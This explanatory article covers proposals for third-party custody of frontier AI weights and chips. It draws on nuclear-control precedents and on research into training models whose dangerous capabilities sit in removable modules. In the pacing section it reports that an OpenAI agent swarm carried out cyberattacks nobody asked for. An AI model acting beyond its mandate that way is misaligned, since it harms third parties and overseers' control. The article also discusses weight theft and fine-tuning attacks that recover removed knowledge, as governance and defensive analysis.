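# Third-party custody of AI model weights and training compute

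## What third-party custody is and why people propose it

Third-party custody of AI is an arrangement in which an outside party, the custodian, holds, controls or performs the sensitive part of a developer's work, while the developer keeps the rest. The sensitive part is whatever could do grave harm if stolen, misused or used without checks. It may be the finished model, a dangerous ability within it, the chips used for training, or a hazardous test. People propose custody for frontier models, the most capable of their time, and some cite international control of nuclear fuel as a precedent. Full schemes are mostly still proposals, but working examples cover parts of the problem, such as encryption that stops a model from running on a machine the model's developer has not approved.

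### Weights, training and use

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into development and deployment. In development, engineers choose the general structure of a neural network and train it on vast amounts of data. Training adjusts the network's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can run the model or alter it. One way to alter it is fine-tuning, which is further, usually much shorter, training that adapts finished weights to a new purpose and can also remove safeguards. Running the model to get answers is called inference. In deployment, many copies can run at once.

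Training takes more computation than any other step in developing an AI model and often runs on thousands of specialised chips in one data centre. "Training compute" can mean those chips or the number of arithmetic operations training takes. A custodian can hold only the chips, though it may count the operations.

Sastry and colleagues point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and that one person's use of them leaves just as much for others. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, and their owner can stop other people from using them. A custodian can therefore control access to chips by holding them, but a custodian of weights also has to worry about any copies made before access was restricted.

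### Three roles for a custodian

A custodian may hold the weights themselves or a key that unlocks them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes one such proposal, "model locking", in which the chips encrypt the weights during training. Researchers can train and test the model on those chips, but they cannot deploy it or move it elsewhere until an oversight body grants a key. The paper recommends pairing the lock with limits on training, because a lock on finished weights does not stop a developer from producing a dangerous model.

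A custodian may instead control a facility, either by running the data centre or by holding a veto over what runs there, while the developer brings its code and data. Sastry and colleagues list multiparty control of risky training runs among their illustrative mechanisms, though they disagree among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable.

A custodian may instead carry out a test or training step that is too hazardous for the developer to do alone, and return the result. Government-run testing of models is the nearest current practice. One institution could fill more than one of these roles, and a custodian that carries out such a step will usually need to hold the model, at least for a while.

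The table sets the three roles beside four more familiar arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who holds | Who decides | Who can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of an asset | Custodian has the weights or a key to them | Custodian, under agreed rules, on release or unlocking | Custodian, if it has readable weights; with a key alone, perhaps only the requests |
| Custody of a facility | Custodian has the chips; developer has code and data | Custodian, on which jobs may run | Custodian sees at least the size and timing of jobs; more depends on the design |
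| Custody of a task | Custodian has whatever the task needs | Custodian, on how to do the work and what leaves the room | Custodian sees the work; developer sees the result |
| Audit | Developer | Developer | Auditor sees non-public information |
| Licensing | Developer | Government agency permits or blocks | Agency sees what the developer must disclose |
| Cloud hosting | Cloud company has the chips; developer controls the weights | Developer, within its contract | Developer, and the cloud company unless the hardware shields the data |
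| Access through an API | Developer | Developer | Developer sees requests and answers; users see answers |

Under custody, unlike the arrangements in the last four rows, the developer cannot go ahead if a third party refuses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing as rigorous outside evaluation of developers' systems and practices against standards, and verification of their safety and security claims, both with deep and secure access to non-public information. Even with that access, an auditor can only report what it finds and cannot stop the developer.

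A licensing agency can refuse permission, but it relies on companies to obey. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a framework of this type in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would require outside testing of the most capable models and let a government agency block or withdraw those that pose unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators inspect aircraft. A company that defied the agency would face penalties but would still have its weights and chips. Custody is meant to prevent such defiance by taking control of both away from the company.

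A cloud company owns the machines its customers use, but it is not a custodian because it runs what they pay for. It would become one only if it took on a duty to refuse certain jobs and an AI developer using its service could not simply move its weights to another host.

Customers use an API (application programming interface) to send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* explains that the model never leaves the developer's control. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a hosting developer can therefore monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access, or shut the model down. The developer thus already controls the public's access to the model much as a custodian would, but nobody controls the developer's own access in this way.

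### Theft, misuse and distrust

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the product of the whole training effort. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to make such theft extremely difficult for non-state actors and, eventually, for states, but the commitment takes effect only if the company observes that its models are proficient at the dangerous tasks it tracks. The argument for third-party custody is that a custodian whose main business is guarding weights may protect them earlier and better than the developer would. This argument is weak if the developer keeps a copy, because a thief then has two places to try.

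The second worry is misuse, and it is clearest when models are released openly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says downloadable models are distinctive partly because developers can neither withdraw access to them nor monitor their use. Contracts do little to make up for this lack of control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the allegation that people used Meta's open models for military purposes although the licence forbade it.

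Restricting access to weights also has drawbacks. The MAIAM paper opposes open release of the most capable tier, but acknowledges that open weights allow private local use, independent auditing and less dependence on a few providers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access without other measures moves the danger to places that are harder to see and govern. Both points are relevant to third-party custody because it adds another gatekeeper.

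The third reason is that a company that would slow down if its competitors did has no good way of knowing whether they have. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter on this problem, reprinted in full in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories describe intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing frontier development. They do not ask for a slowdown now.

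In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, but they want faster work on verification technology so that parties who distrust one another can make agreements. Verification is difficult for physical as well as political reasons. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks the same as one where it is answering questions about recipes, as Aditya Sinha writes in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. A custodian that runs the chips is inside the building, so in principle it could tell each rival whether the other is keeping to a limit without showing either one the other's code.

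### The pacing debate

Two essays by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adopted the letter's language of pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic harm.

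Under his plan, each frontier company would first give a team of outside evaluators employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits, and finally those countries' governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also reports that he backs restrictions on chip sales to China and stronger protection against model theft, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that AI development needs pacing.

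*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, turns to legislation. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Amodei still calls a halt to development "both infeasible and undesirable".

None of the three steps or five principles places weights, keys or chips with a third party. They combine auditing by evaluators with licensing by an agency that may forbid activities. The speed limit comes closest to custody. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the proposal, under which a markedly more capable model could not be used to help improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. This rule restricts use but leaves the model with the company that built it. A custodian with the decryption key could block the forbidden use, but it would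 have to distinguish research on future models from every other use or else block all use.

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that such a waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with wide uncertainty. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the US lead over China allows, so it would probably need an international agreement. That is the stronger reason for custody, because an agreement between hostile states cannot depend on one company's good faith.

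Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies are giving embedded evaluators less than full employee access, partly to protect their intellectual property. The same objection will be stronger against custody, which requires companies to do more than let outsiders inspect their systems.

### Why copying is the central difficulty

Model weights are stored as a file, and a stolen copy works as well as the original. Because the original stays in place, the owner may not notice the theft. *The Open-Weight Paradox* says that published weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges" and concludes that governance should shift to the hardware.

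For a sense of scale, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which here means weights. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, or 22.4 trillion bits. A link that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second would transfer them in a little over six hours.

The real file is smaller. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists a format with about four bits per weight, and a blog post by the software developer Willison (2026) puts the download at 1.56 terabytes. Transferring it would take about three and a half hours at the same speed, or 21 minutes on a link ten times as fast. Slowing the link to one megabit per second would help the defender by stretching the transfer to 144 days, but it wouldn't stop someone who can walk out with a disk.

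Running a stolen copy of a model's weights is harder than taking it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI models. A lone thief with a laptop could not run a model of that size, but a state or a large company could, which is why proposals to guard weights so often turn into proposals to guard chips.

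A rival also does not always need the weights file to copy a model's behaviour. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce the behaviour of a more advanced one. The developer has an easier route, since it could train the model again with the same data, code and people.

A limited search of news reports and research papers found no case in which a frontier developer gave its only copy of a model to a neutral party. The search did not cover commercial escrow firms or national laboratories, where such a deposit might attract little notice. The closest working practice it found restrains the customer rather than the model's builder. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released a preview of a standard called Weight Custody Manifest, which Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights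 to approved hardware* (2026) describes. The builder sends encrypted weights to a customer, and a key broker releases the key only to hardware that proves it meets the builder's conditions.

### Four conditions for custody

A custody arrangement has to meet four conditions if it is to do what its proponents want.

*The sensitive part must be separable* from what the developer keeps, so that the custodian can take only that part. With chips, a wall can separate the two. Separating them inside a model is much harder because, according to the threat-actor paper, the skills in biology, chemistry and programming that make frontier models valuable also seem to be the ones that make them dangerous.

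*Custody must be exclusive*, meaning that no usable copy or equivalent remains outside the custodian's control. A forgotten backup, a distilled imitation, or a second cluster of chips on which the developer can repeat the training would each break this condition. A custodian who holds only one of several copies may help guard against loss but cannot prevent anyone from using the model.

*The developer must keep something useful.* The benign capability is what the developer can still do without the sensitive part. Exclusivity would be simple if developers surrendered everything, but few would agree to that. Leaving them more makes them more likely to join, but it also gives them more chances to rebuild what they gave up.

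*The custodian must be accountable.* Someone has to be able to check how it uses its power to grant or refuse access, and to correct it. Sastry and colleagues warn that control over compute can concentrate power, and a custodian of frontier models would have a great deal of power. A court or government could also demand whatever the custodian holds in readable form. In January 2026 a US federal judge ordered OpenAI to hand over twenty million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it. The Atlantic Council notes that OpenAI could comply because the records were on its servers.

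## The nuclear precedent: an international body does the dangerous work

In March 1946, seven months after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, five consultants to the US State Department proposed a form of third-party custody for nuclear technology. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, recommended that an international Atomic Development Authority own and run the dangerous parts of nuclear work everywhere, while nations and companies did the rest. The consultants were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, three company executives, and their chairman David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency. They reported to a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official.

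### Why the consultants wanted a monopoly

The consultants first considered, and unanimously rejected, a more modest plan in which each nation would run its own nuclear industry, promise not to build bombs, and admit inspectors. Much of the process for making power-station fuel is the same as for making bomb material, so inspectors could see what a plant was doing without knowing what its owners intended. The consultants cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check up on people as well as instruments. They doubted that good scientists would want the job. They also expected that constantly questioning a nation's good faith would worsen the rivalry that inspection was supposed to contain.

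A monopoly would make the inspectors' task easier. If the Authority alone may mine uranium, anyone else's uranium mine is a violation, whatever the owner plans to do with the ore. Barnard and colleagues thought it far easier to find an operation that should not exist than to catch the misuse of a lawful one. The same reasoning could apply to data centres, whose purpose is just as hard to tell from outside. If a custodian ran all the large data centres, inspectors would only have to look for large ones it did not run.

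### Sorting dangerous work from safe work

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could do so after small changes: obtaining uranium, turning it into enough bomb material of the right quality, and building the weapon. Bomb material meant either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, or plutonium, which reactors make from ordinary uranium. "Denatured" fuel is bomb material mixed with another form of the same element, so that it still runs a reactor but does not readily explode. The table shows how the report divided the work.

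| Activity | Who would do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Authority | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | Authority | Makes bomb material |
| Making and separating plutonium | Authority | Makes bomb material, with power as a by-product |
| Research on atomic explosives | Authority | Leads to weapons, and could reveal new dangers |
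| Using radioactive tracers in science and medicine | Anyone | Cannot contribute to a weapon |
| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Nations, under licence | Too little material, of the wrong quality |
| Running power reactors on denatured fuel | Nations, under licence and supervision | Diversion would be slow and conspicuous |

The consultants kept the monopoly narrow because they thought a complete one would be hard to live under and would lose support. Even so, the Authority would have been an enormous business, producing roughly half of all atomic power, because every kilowatt from a safe power reactor would require about one kilowatt from the dangerous plants that made its fuel.

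They also warned that the line between dangerous and safe work "will not stay fixed", so they wanted the Authority to do its own research, even on explosives. An agency that only inspected would not recognise a factory that used an unfamiliar principle. An AI custodian would need similar expertise, since a better training method can make a once harmless number of chips dangerous.

The consultants acknowledged that the Authority could not have defended its plants against the countries they stood in. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations, so that a country that seized those on its own soil would gain no lead over others that could do the same. Chips could be spread in the same way. Spreading complete copies of a model's weights could also maintain this balance, but at serious risk, because every host country could seize the whole model.

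### How much safety denaturing bought

Nations could run reactors safely under this plan only because their fuel would be denatured, meaning mixed with a material that ordinary chemistry cannot remove because it is chemically identical to the bomb material. Removing it would take a smaller plant of the same general type as the wartime enrichment works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The consultants estimated that a country diverting the fuel from one power reactor would need two or three years to make a small number of weapons from it.

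In April 1946 the State Department (1946) published a correction by twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer, because some readers had taken denaturing for a complete solution. The scientists estimated that a country would need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. A country that already had such a plant would need only months. In some cases denaturing would make a weapon much weaker but not prevent it. The scientists still expected denaturing to help as one part of a larger system, but they thought no system could rely on it alone.

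Denaturing therefore delayed weapon-making, and the length of the delay depended on whether anyone had a hidden separation plant. Similarly, the value of trying to remove dangerous capabilities from an AI model depends on how quickly someone could restore them and with what equipment.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes how Baruch altered the consultants' design. He kept the international authority but gave it a looser "dominion" over uranium in the ground instead of ownership. He doubted that denaturing would prevent diversion. He also added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them.

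Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that nations first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and then set up a system of control. Under the American plan, by contrast, the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working, and its negotiators never defined the conditions that would require it to give them up. Gromyko later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable".

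Ten of the commission's twelve members approved a version of the American plan in December 1946, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In 1948, the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution endorsing the commission's work. The General Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

Wu finds that American planners worked hard on making control effective but gave little thought to what the Soviet Union could accept. Their estimates of how long the Soviet Union would take to get a bomb ranged from five to 25 years, which encouraged them to hold out for their own terms. Soviet leaders had reason to fear that foreign managers and inspectors would learn where the country was weak. The United States had sent most of its army home and relied on the bomb to compensate. Each side would have had to give up its main protection before it could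 be sure of the other.

No one ever set up the Authority, so its failure is little evidence about whether an international body could have run the plants. It is better evidence about the order in which the parties would have had to take risks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites one author who concludes that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead. The same author notes that the superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, only after each had become vulnerable to the other. If the leading country proposed an AI custodian but kept its own best models until the last stage, its rivals would raise the Soviet objection again.

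### Sharing the output of an enrichment plant

Later arrangements internationalised single steps of nuclear work, especially enrichment, which raises the proportion of uranium-235 in uranium. The same kind of plant can enrich uranium to the low level that power stations need or the high level that bombs need. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a joint study by the US National Academies and the Russian Academy of Sciences, examines whether shared plants could give countries fuel without giving each of them the means to make bombs.

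The oldest of the study's examples, Urenco, is a consortium of Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. The study concludes that they joined forces largely to share the cost of developing an enrichment plant. Urenco differs from custody by an outside party because its owners all wanted the technology themselves. It also shows how knowledge can leak from a shared project. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch firm that worked for Urenco, took Pakistan designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Pakistan used the designs in its bomb programme.

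Russia's International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk, in Siberia, is closer to custody. Partner countries buy a stake and a claim on the output, while Russia keeps the technology. The partners gain a supply of fuel but have to trust Russia, which is not neutral and has had nuclear weapons since 1949. An AI version would let members of a consortium use a model without holding its weights.

After Kazakhstan joined the Angarsk centre, it indicated that it no longer wanted its own enrichment plant. This is the best evidence in the academies' study that a share in someone else's plant can replace a national one, but it is a single case, and a loss of interest is easier to reverse than a treaty commitment. According to the study, an international staff makes military use of a plant harder to hide, but may also spread the knowledge of how to build one.

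### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. The reserve is meant to keep countries from building enrichment plants out of fear that foreign suppliers will cut them off. Donors gave about $150 million to fund it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, pledged the first $50 million, and governments and the European Union gave the rest.

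The bank holds 90 tonnes of low enriched uranium, roughly one full load for a large power reactor. The last delivery arrived on 10 December 2019, according to the Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched uranium*. The IAEA owns the uranium, but a Kazakh metals plant owns the site, and Kazakh law governs the site's safety and security, according to the IAEA's *Safety security and safeguards*. The IAEA, like the Authority of 1946, therefore depends on the country where its property is kept.

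A state can draw on the bank only as a last resort. *Fully Stocked and Operational*, Jawerth's article for the IAEA, explains that exceptional circumstances must have disrupted the fuel supply to a power plant, and that the state must be unable to buy fuel on the market or get it any other way. The state must also have accepted IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material, be in good standing with the inspectors, and pay for the fuel, but it does not have to renounce enrichment.

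No state had asked for any of the fuel when the host plant last reported on the matter, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The bank could still be useful, since insurance can reassure people who never make a claim. But no state is known to have given up enrichment because of it. The academies' study offers a likely reason. At a 2007 workshop in Vienna, participants from a range of countries rejected any agreement never to enrich uranium, and said that an offer to take away their spent fuel would attract them more than a guaranteed supply of fresh fuel.

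Kazakhstan may yet take on a more direct kind of custody, in which it would take possession of sensitive material from the country that made it. Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran's uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Kazakhstan was willing to hold Iran's uranium, enriched close to weapons grade, if Iran and the United States reached a deal.

### Training as enrichment

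Sastry and colleagues compare uranium and AI in detail. Mining and processing produce a uranium concentrate, which an enrichment plant turns into fuel or bomb material. Chip factories produce chips, which developers use to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long and expensive, and outsiders might be able to monitor them. The comparison is loose because a chip is not the material that goes through the process. They suggest likening a single chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant, with data in the place of uranium.

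*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) starts instead with how to distribute the benefits of AI. It describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international partnership that would develop or acquire advanced AI and give its members access. It names the fuel bank and the Atomic Development Authority as models of organisations that hold and control a powerful technology. More speculatively, it suggests offering access as a reward to countries that accept strict rules on AI.

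The fuel bank's record gives little support to that last idea, although the Collaborative's offer might be worth more. A country can usually buy reactor fuel elsewhere, but it might have no other source for the most capable models. The risk is greater too. Low-enriched uranium must be enriched further before it can be used in a bomb, while a general-purpose model may be dangerous as its users receive it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the Collaborative might struggle to spread the benefits without also spreading dangerous technology.

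### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of material, so a theft of uranium shows up as a shortfall. Copying a weights file leaves no shortfall, because the original stays where it was. Stolen weights are also more useful to a thief than stolen bomb designs. Sastry and colleagues point out that bomb designs have often been of little use to states that lacked the material and skills to build a weapon, whereas published weights let a person with moderate expertise skip the enormous computation that training required.

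Reactor fuel also runs out, so a country that depends on a supplier has to come back for more, which gives the supplier continuing leverage. Model weights don't get used up, so a custodian that hands them over loses that leverage at once. It could keep its leverage by offering only API access, although Ho and colleagues note that users might still manage to imitate the model.

Nuclear material is also easier to measure than AI capability. The IAEA treats uranium that is at least 20 percent uranium-235 as directly usable in a nuclear explosive, and a laboratory can measure that proportion. AI capability is broad and continuous, so regulators use the number of operations in training as a proxy. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

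Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives several reasons why such a number is a poor substitute for an enrichment level. A developer can keep a large model private and distil it into a smaller one that falls below the threshold. Fine-tuning typically needs less than 1 percent of the original training computation. A finished model can also perform better by computing for longer before it answers. Efficiency also improves quickly, and the computing cost of a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, according to estimates cited by Ho and colleagues. The consultants of 1946 expected their dividing line to move from time to time, but a line based on computation would need constant revision.

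AI looks easier to control than nuclear technology only in its supply chain. Nuclear exporters have agreed to restrict certain goods that have both civil and military uses, and each of these goods has between six and 59 manufacturers, according to Sastry and colleagues. Some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. But chips are harder for border guards to detect because they give off no radiation.

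### The critics and the case for chips

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) think these differences should rule out the nuclear model altogether. They describe the international nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. Uranium and plutonium meet that condition, but in their view nothing in AI does. They argue that smugglers already move advanced chips to China in large numbers and that the dominance of a few chip companies is temporary.

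They add that AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Finally, they argue that even an old, crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. They would rather build on bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization that set standards for widely available technologies.

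The most serious problem with reviving the 1946 plan for AI is that AI has so many uses. The consultants could leave tracers and research reactors to nations because neither could physically produce a bomb. It is much harder to name a large AI training run that could not produce something dangerous, so an AI authority would have to take over far more harmless work. The argument about gradual value is a weaker objection to custody. A custodian that lost an old model would lose less than one that lost a bomb, though it would have to keep taking in new models as AI advanced. Horowitz and Kahn also concede that a breakthrough to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could give its owner a lasting advantage.

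Hatz replies to critics that a precedent can be useful even where two technologies differ, because it can show what will not work. A more specific reply is that the precedent applies to chips but was never a good guide to weights. Chips resemble centrifuges because inspectors can count them and each chip can be in only one data centre at a time. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes one of several current treaty plans, a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

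This reply to the copying objection holds only for models that nobody has trained yet. Centrifuge controls work because a country without enriched uranium has to produce it. Chip controls cannot recall a model that someone has already published or stolen, although they can limit how many copies a thief can run.

This approach also depends on chip-making staying concentrated for long enough, and experts disagree about whether it will. Ansari quotes Belfield's judgement that smuggling is fairly small and that China is years, if not decades, from making equivalent chips itself, but also cites an apparently more recent trend towards parity in Chinese designs. Ansari's sources estimate that developing chips with built-in governance controls would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to come into use. The controls would therefore be in place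 five and a half to eight years after work began, and would be of little use if China no longer needed foreign chips by then.

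## Training a model so that dangerous capabilities can be held apart

If a dangerous ability sat in its own part of a model, a custodian could hold that part while the developer kept the rest. Ordinary training does not allow this, because it spreads what a model learns about viruses or hacking across weights that the model also uses for everything else. Two papers from June and July 2026 describe ways to keep an ability separate. One method steers each kind of knowledge into a removable module, and the other hides an ability in a published model behind a secret key. The results show how far small models can be divided, but neither team tested the arrangement with a custodian, since each held all the pieces itself.

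### How GRAM steers learning into modules

During training, a model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts that weight slightly. Researchers call these corrections gradients, and normally every weight receives them from every text. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, that sends some gradients only to chosen weights. Most of the team works at the company AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic.

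The researchers first sort the training text. In their most realistic experiment, the general data were educational web pages, scientific papers and program code. Four smaller collections covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language that stood in for specialised or private code. The researchers labelled each document by its collection, so they did not have to judge documents one by one. Each small collection held about 40 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.25 percent of the total.

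Next they change the network. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a block of artificial neurons through which all text passes. GRAM places four smaller blocks beside it, one for each collection and each a tenth as wide as the main block. The small blocks for one collection, taken across all the layers, form a capability module. If *h* is the signal that enters a layer's blocks, the signal that leaves them is

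*E*<sub>core</sub>(*h*) + *m*<sub>1</sub>*E*<sub>1</sub>(*h*) + *m*<sub>2</sub>*E*<sub>2</sub>(*h*) + *m*<sub>3</sub>*E*<sub>3</sub>(*h*) + *m*<sub>4</sub>*E*<sub>4</sub>(*h*)

Each *E* is the calculation one block performs, and each *m* is a switch set to 1 (on) or 0 (off). During training, the label on a batch of text determines how the switches are set and which weights change. The table gives the rules for the realistic experiment. "General weights" means all weights outside the modules.

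| Batch of text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| General | General weights, plus one random module in a fifth of batches | All the weights that made the prediction |
| Virology | General weights and the virology module | The virology module every time; the general weights half the time |
| Cybersecurity, nuclear physics or Lisp | General weights and the matching module | The matching module every time; the general weights half the time |

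Switching on a random module for some batches of general text teaches the model to handle ordinary text equally well with modules on or off. After training, anyone with the weights can remove a module from every calculation by setting its switch to zero or deleting the module. Four switches, each on or off, give 16 versions of the model from a single training run.

### What remains after removal

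Roland and colleagues compare each model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. Their measure, the compute ratio, is 1 if a model predicts a kind of text as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 if it does only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. Perfect removal would bring the ratio for the removed subject to 0 and leave the ratios for other subjects at 1.

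Their smallest experiment used two million computer-generated children's stories on 48 topics and a model with 26 million parameters. Four topics, including "Alien Encounters", played the part of dangerous knowledge. The researchers compared GRAM with several other methods:

- Data filtering trains a separate model from scratch for each version, leaving out the restricted text.
- The adapter method trains one filtered model and then adds a small set of extra weights, known as a LoRA adapter, for each restricted topic.
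- MaxEnt is a form of unlearning. It takes a finished model and trains it to be as uncertain as possible about the restricted topics.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

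A ratio of 0.77 is consistent with a good removal, because the filtered models scored 0.78 without ever having seen the removed stories. A model can predict most of a story about aliens from what it has learned in other stories. The effect of the removal is clearer in what the model writes. One test story began with a boy called Samuel hearing a strange whirring sound outside his home. GRAM continued it with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was deleted.

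In the same story experiments, stricter separation also weakened the model on general stories. When the researchers never updated the general weights on restricted stories, the ratio was 0.69 on removed topics and 0.90 on general stories. When they always updated them, the ratios rose to 0.89 and 0.97. A developer would prefer the second setting, but a custodian would prefer the first. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the first setting, with the general weights frozen whenever the model trains on sensitive text, but the paper's realistic runs froze them only about half the time.

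Those runs used a model with 800 million parameters and 16 billion tokens of general text. Roland and colleagues found that GRAM kept nearly all of the ordinary model's general performance and nearly matched filtering on both the subjects it kept and those it removed. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five versions they compared, while GRAM needed one. The adapters did about as well as GRAM until the researchers switched on several at once and they interfered with one another. GRAM's modules worked together without loss, although the model had never trained with all of them on.

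The team then tested whether an attacker could recover a removed subject. They fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from that subject, repeating the text up to 200 times. The filtered, GRAM and adapter versions resisted about equally well. Fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt's removal, which suggests that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. This was a small attack, and the researchers expect that someone with much more data or computing power could partly restore the subject even in a filtered model.

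Finally, they trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects, and recovered less under attack. The researchers suspect this is because small models mostly learn how language works in general, so they have less specialised knowledge to lose.

This trend gives a custodian only limited reassurance. Roland and colleagues add in a blog post on the work that the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A custodian needs to know what a model can do, and a model that falls further behind a very capable one may still be dangerous. The attack also used half a million tokens at every model size. That was about a fifth of the smallest models' training text on each restricted subject, but only about 0.2 percent of the largest models'. Some of the improved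 resistance must come from the attack becoming relatively smaller.

The GRAM experiments used models far smaller than those at the frontier. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is 560 times larger than the largest GRAM model. The experiments all measured how well a model predicts text, and none tested whether it could carry out a cyberattack or help someone grow a virus. Roland and colleagues also do not know how further training to follow instructions would affect the separation, which it could strengthen or weaken.

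### What a custodian could take from GRAM

Each module in the 800-million-parameter model had 49.2 million weights, or about 98 megabytes at two bytes per weight. A custodian could store that easily, but a thief could copy it over a one-gigabit link in less than a second. Turning the module back on fully restores the ability and leaves general performance unchanged, so approved users would lose no capability by having to go through a custodian. A module is useless without the general weights, so a custodian that wanted to serve those users itself would need a copy of those weights too.

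Exclusive custody is harder because a developer that trains with GRAM has every module when training ends, and would have to hand over the dangerous ones and delete all its copies of them. The adapter results suggest a better approach, in which the developer could train only on filtered text and give the finished model to a custodian. The custodian would then add the dangerous capability in its own facility, using data the developer does not hold, so the developer would never have had that capability.

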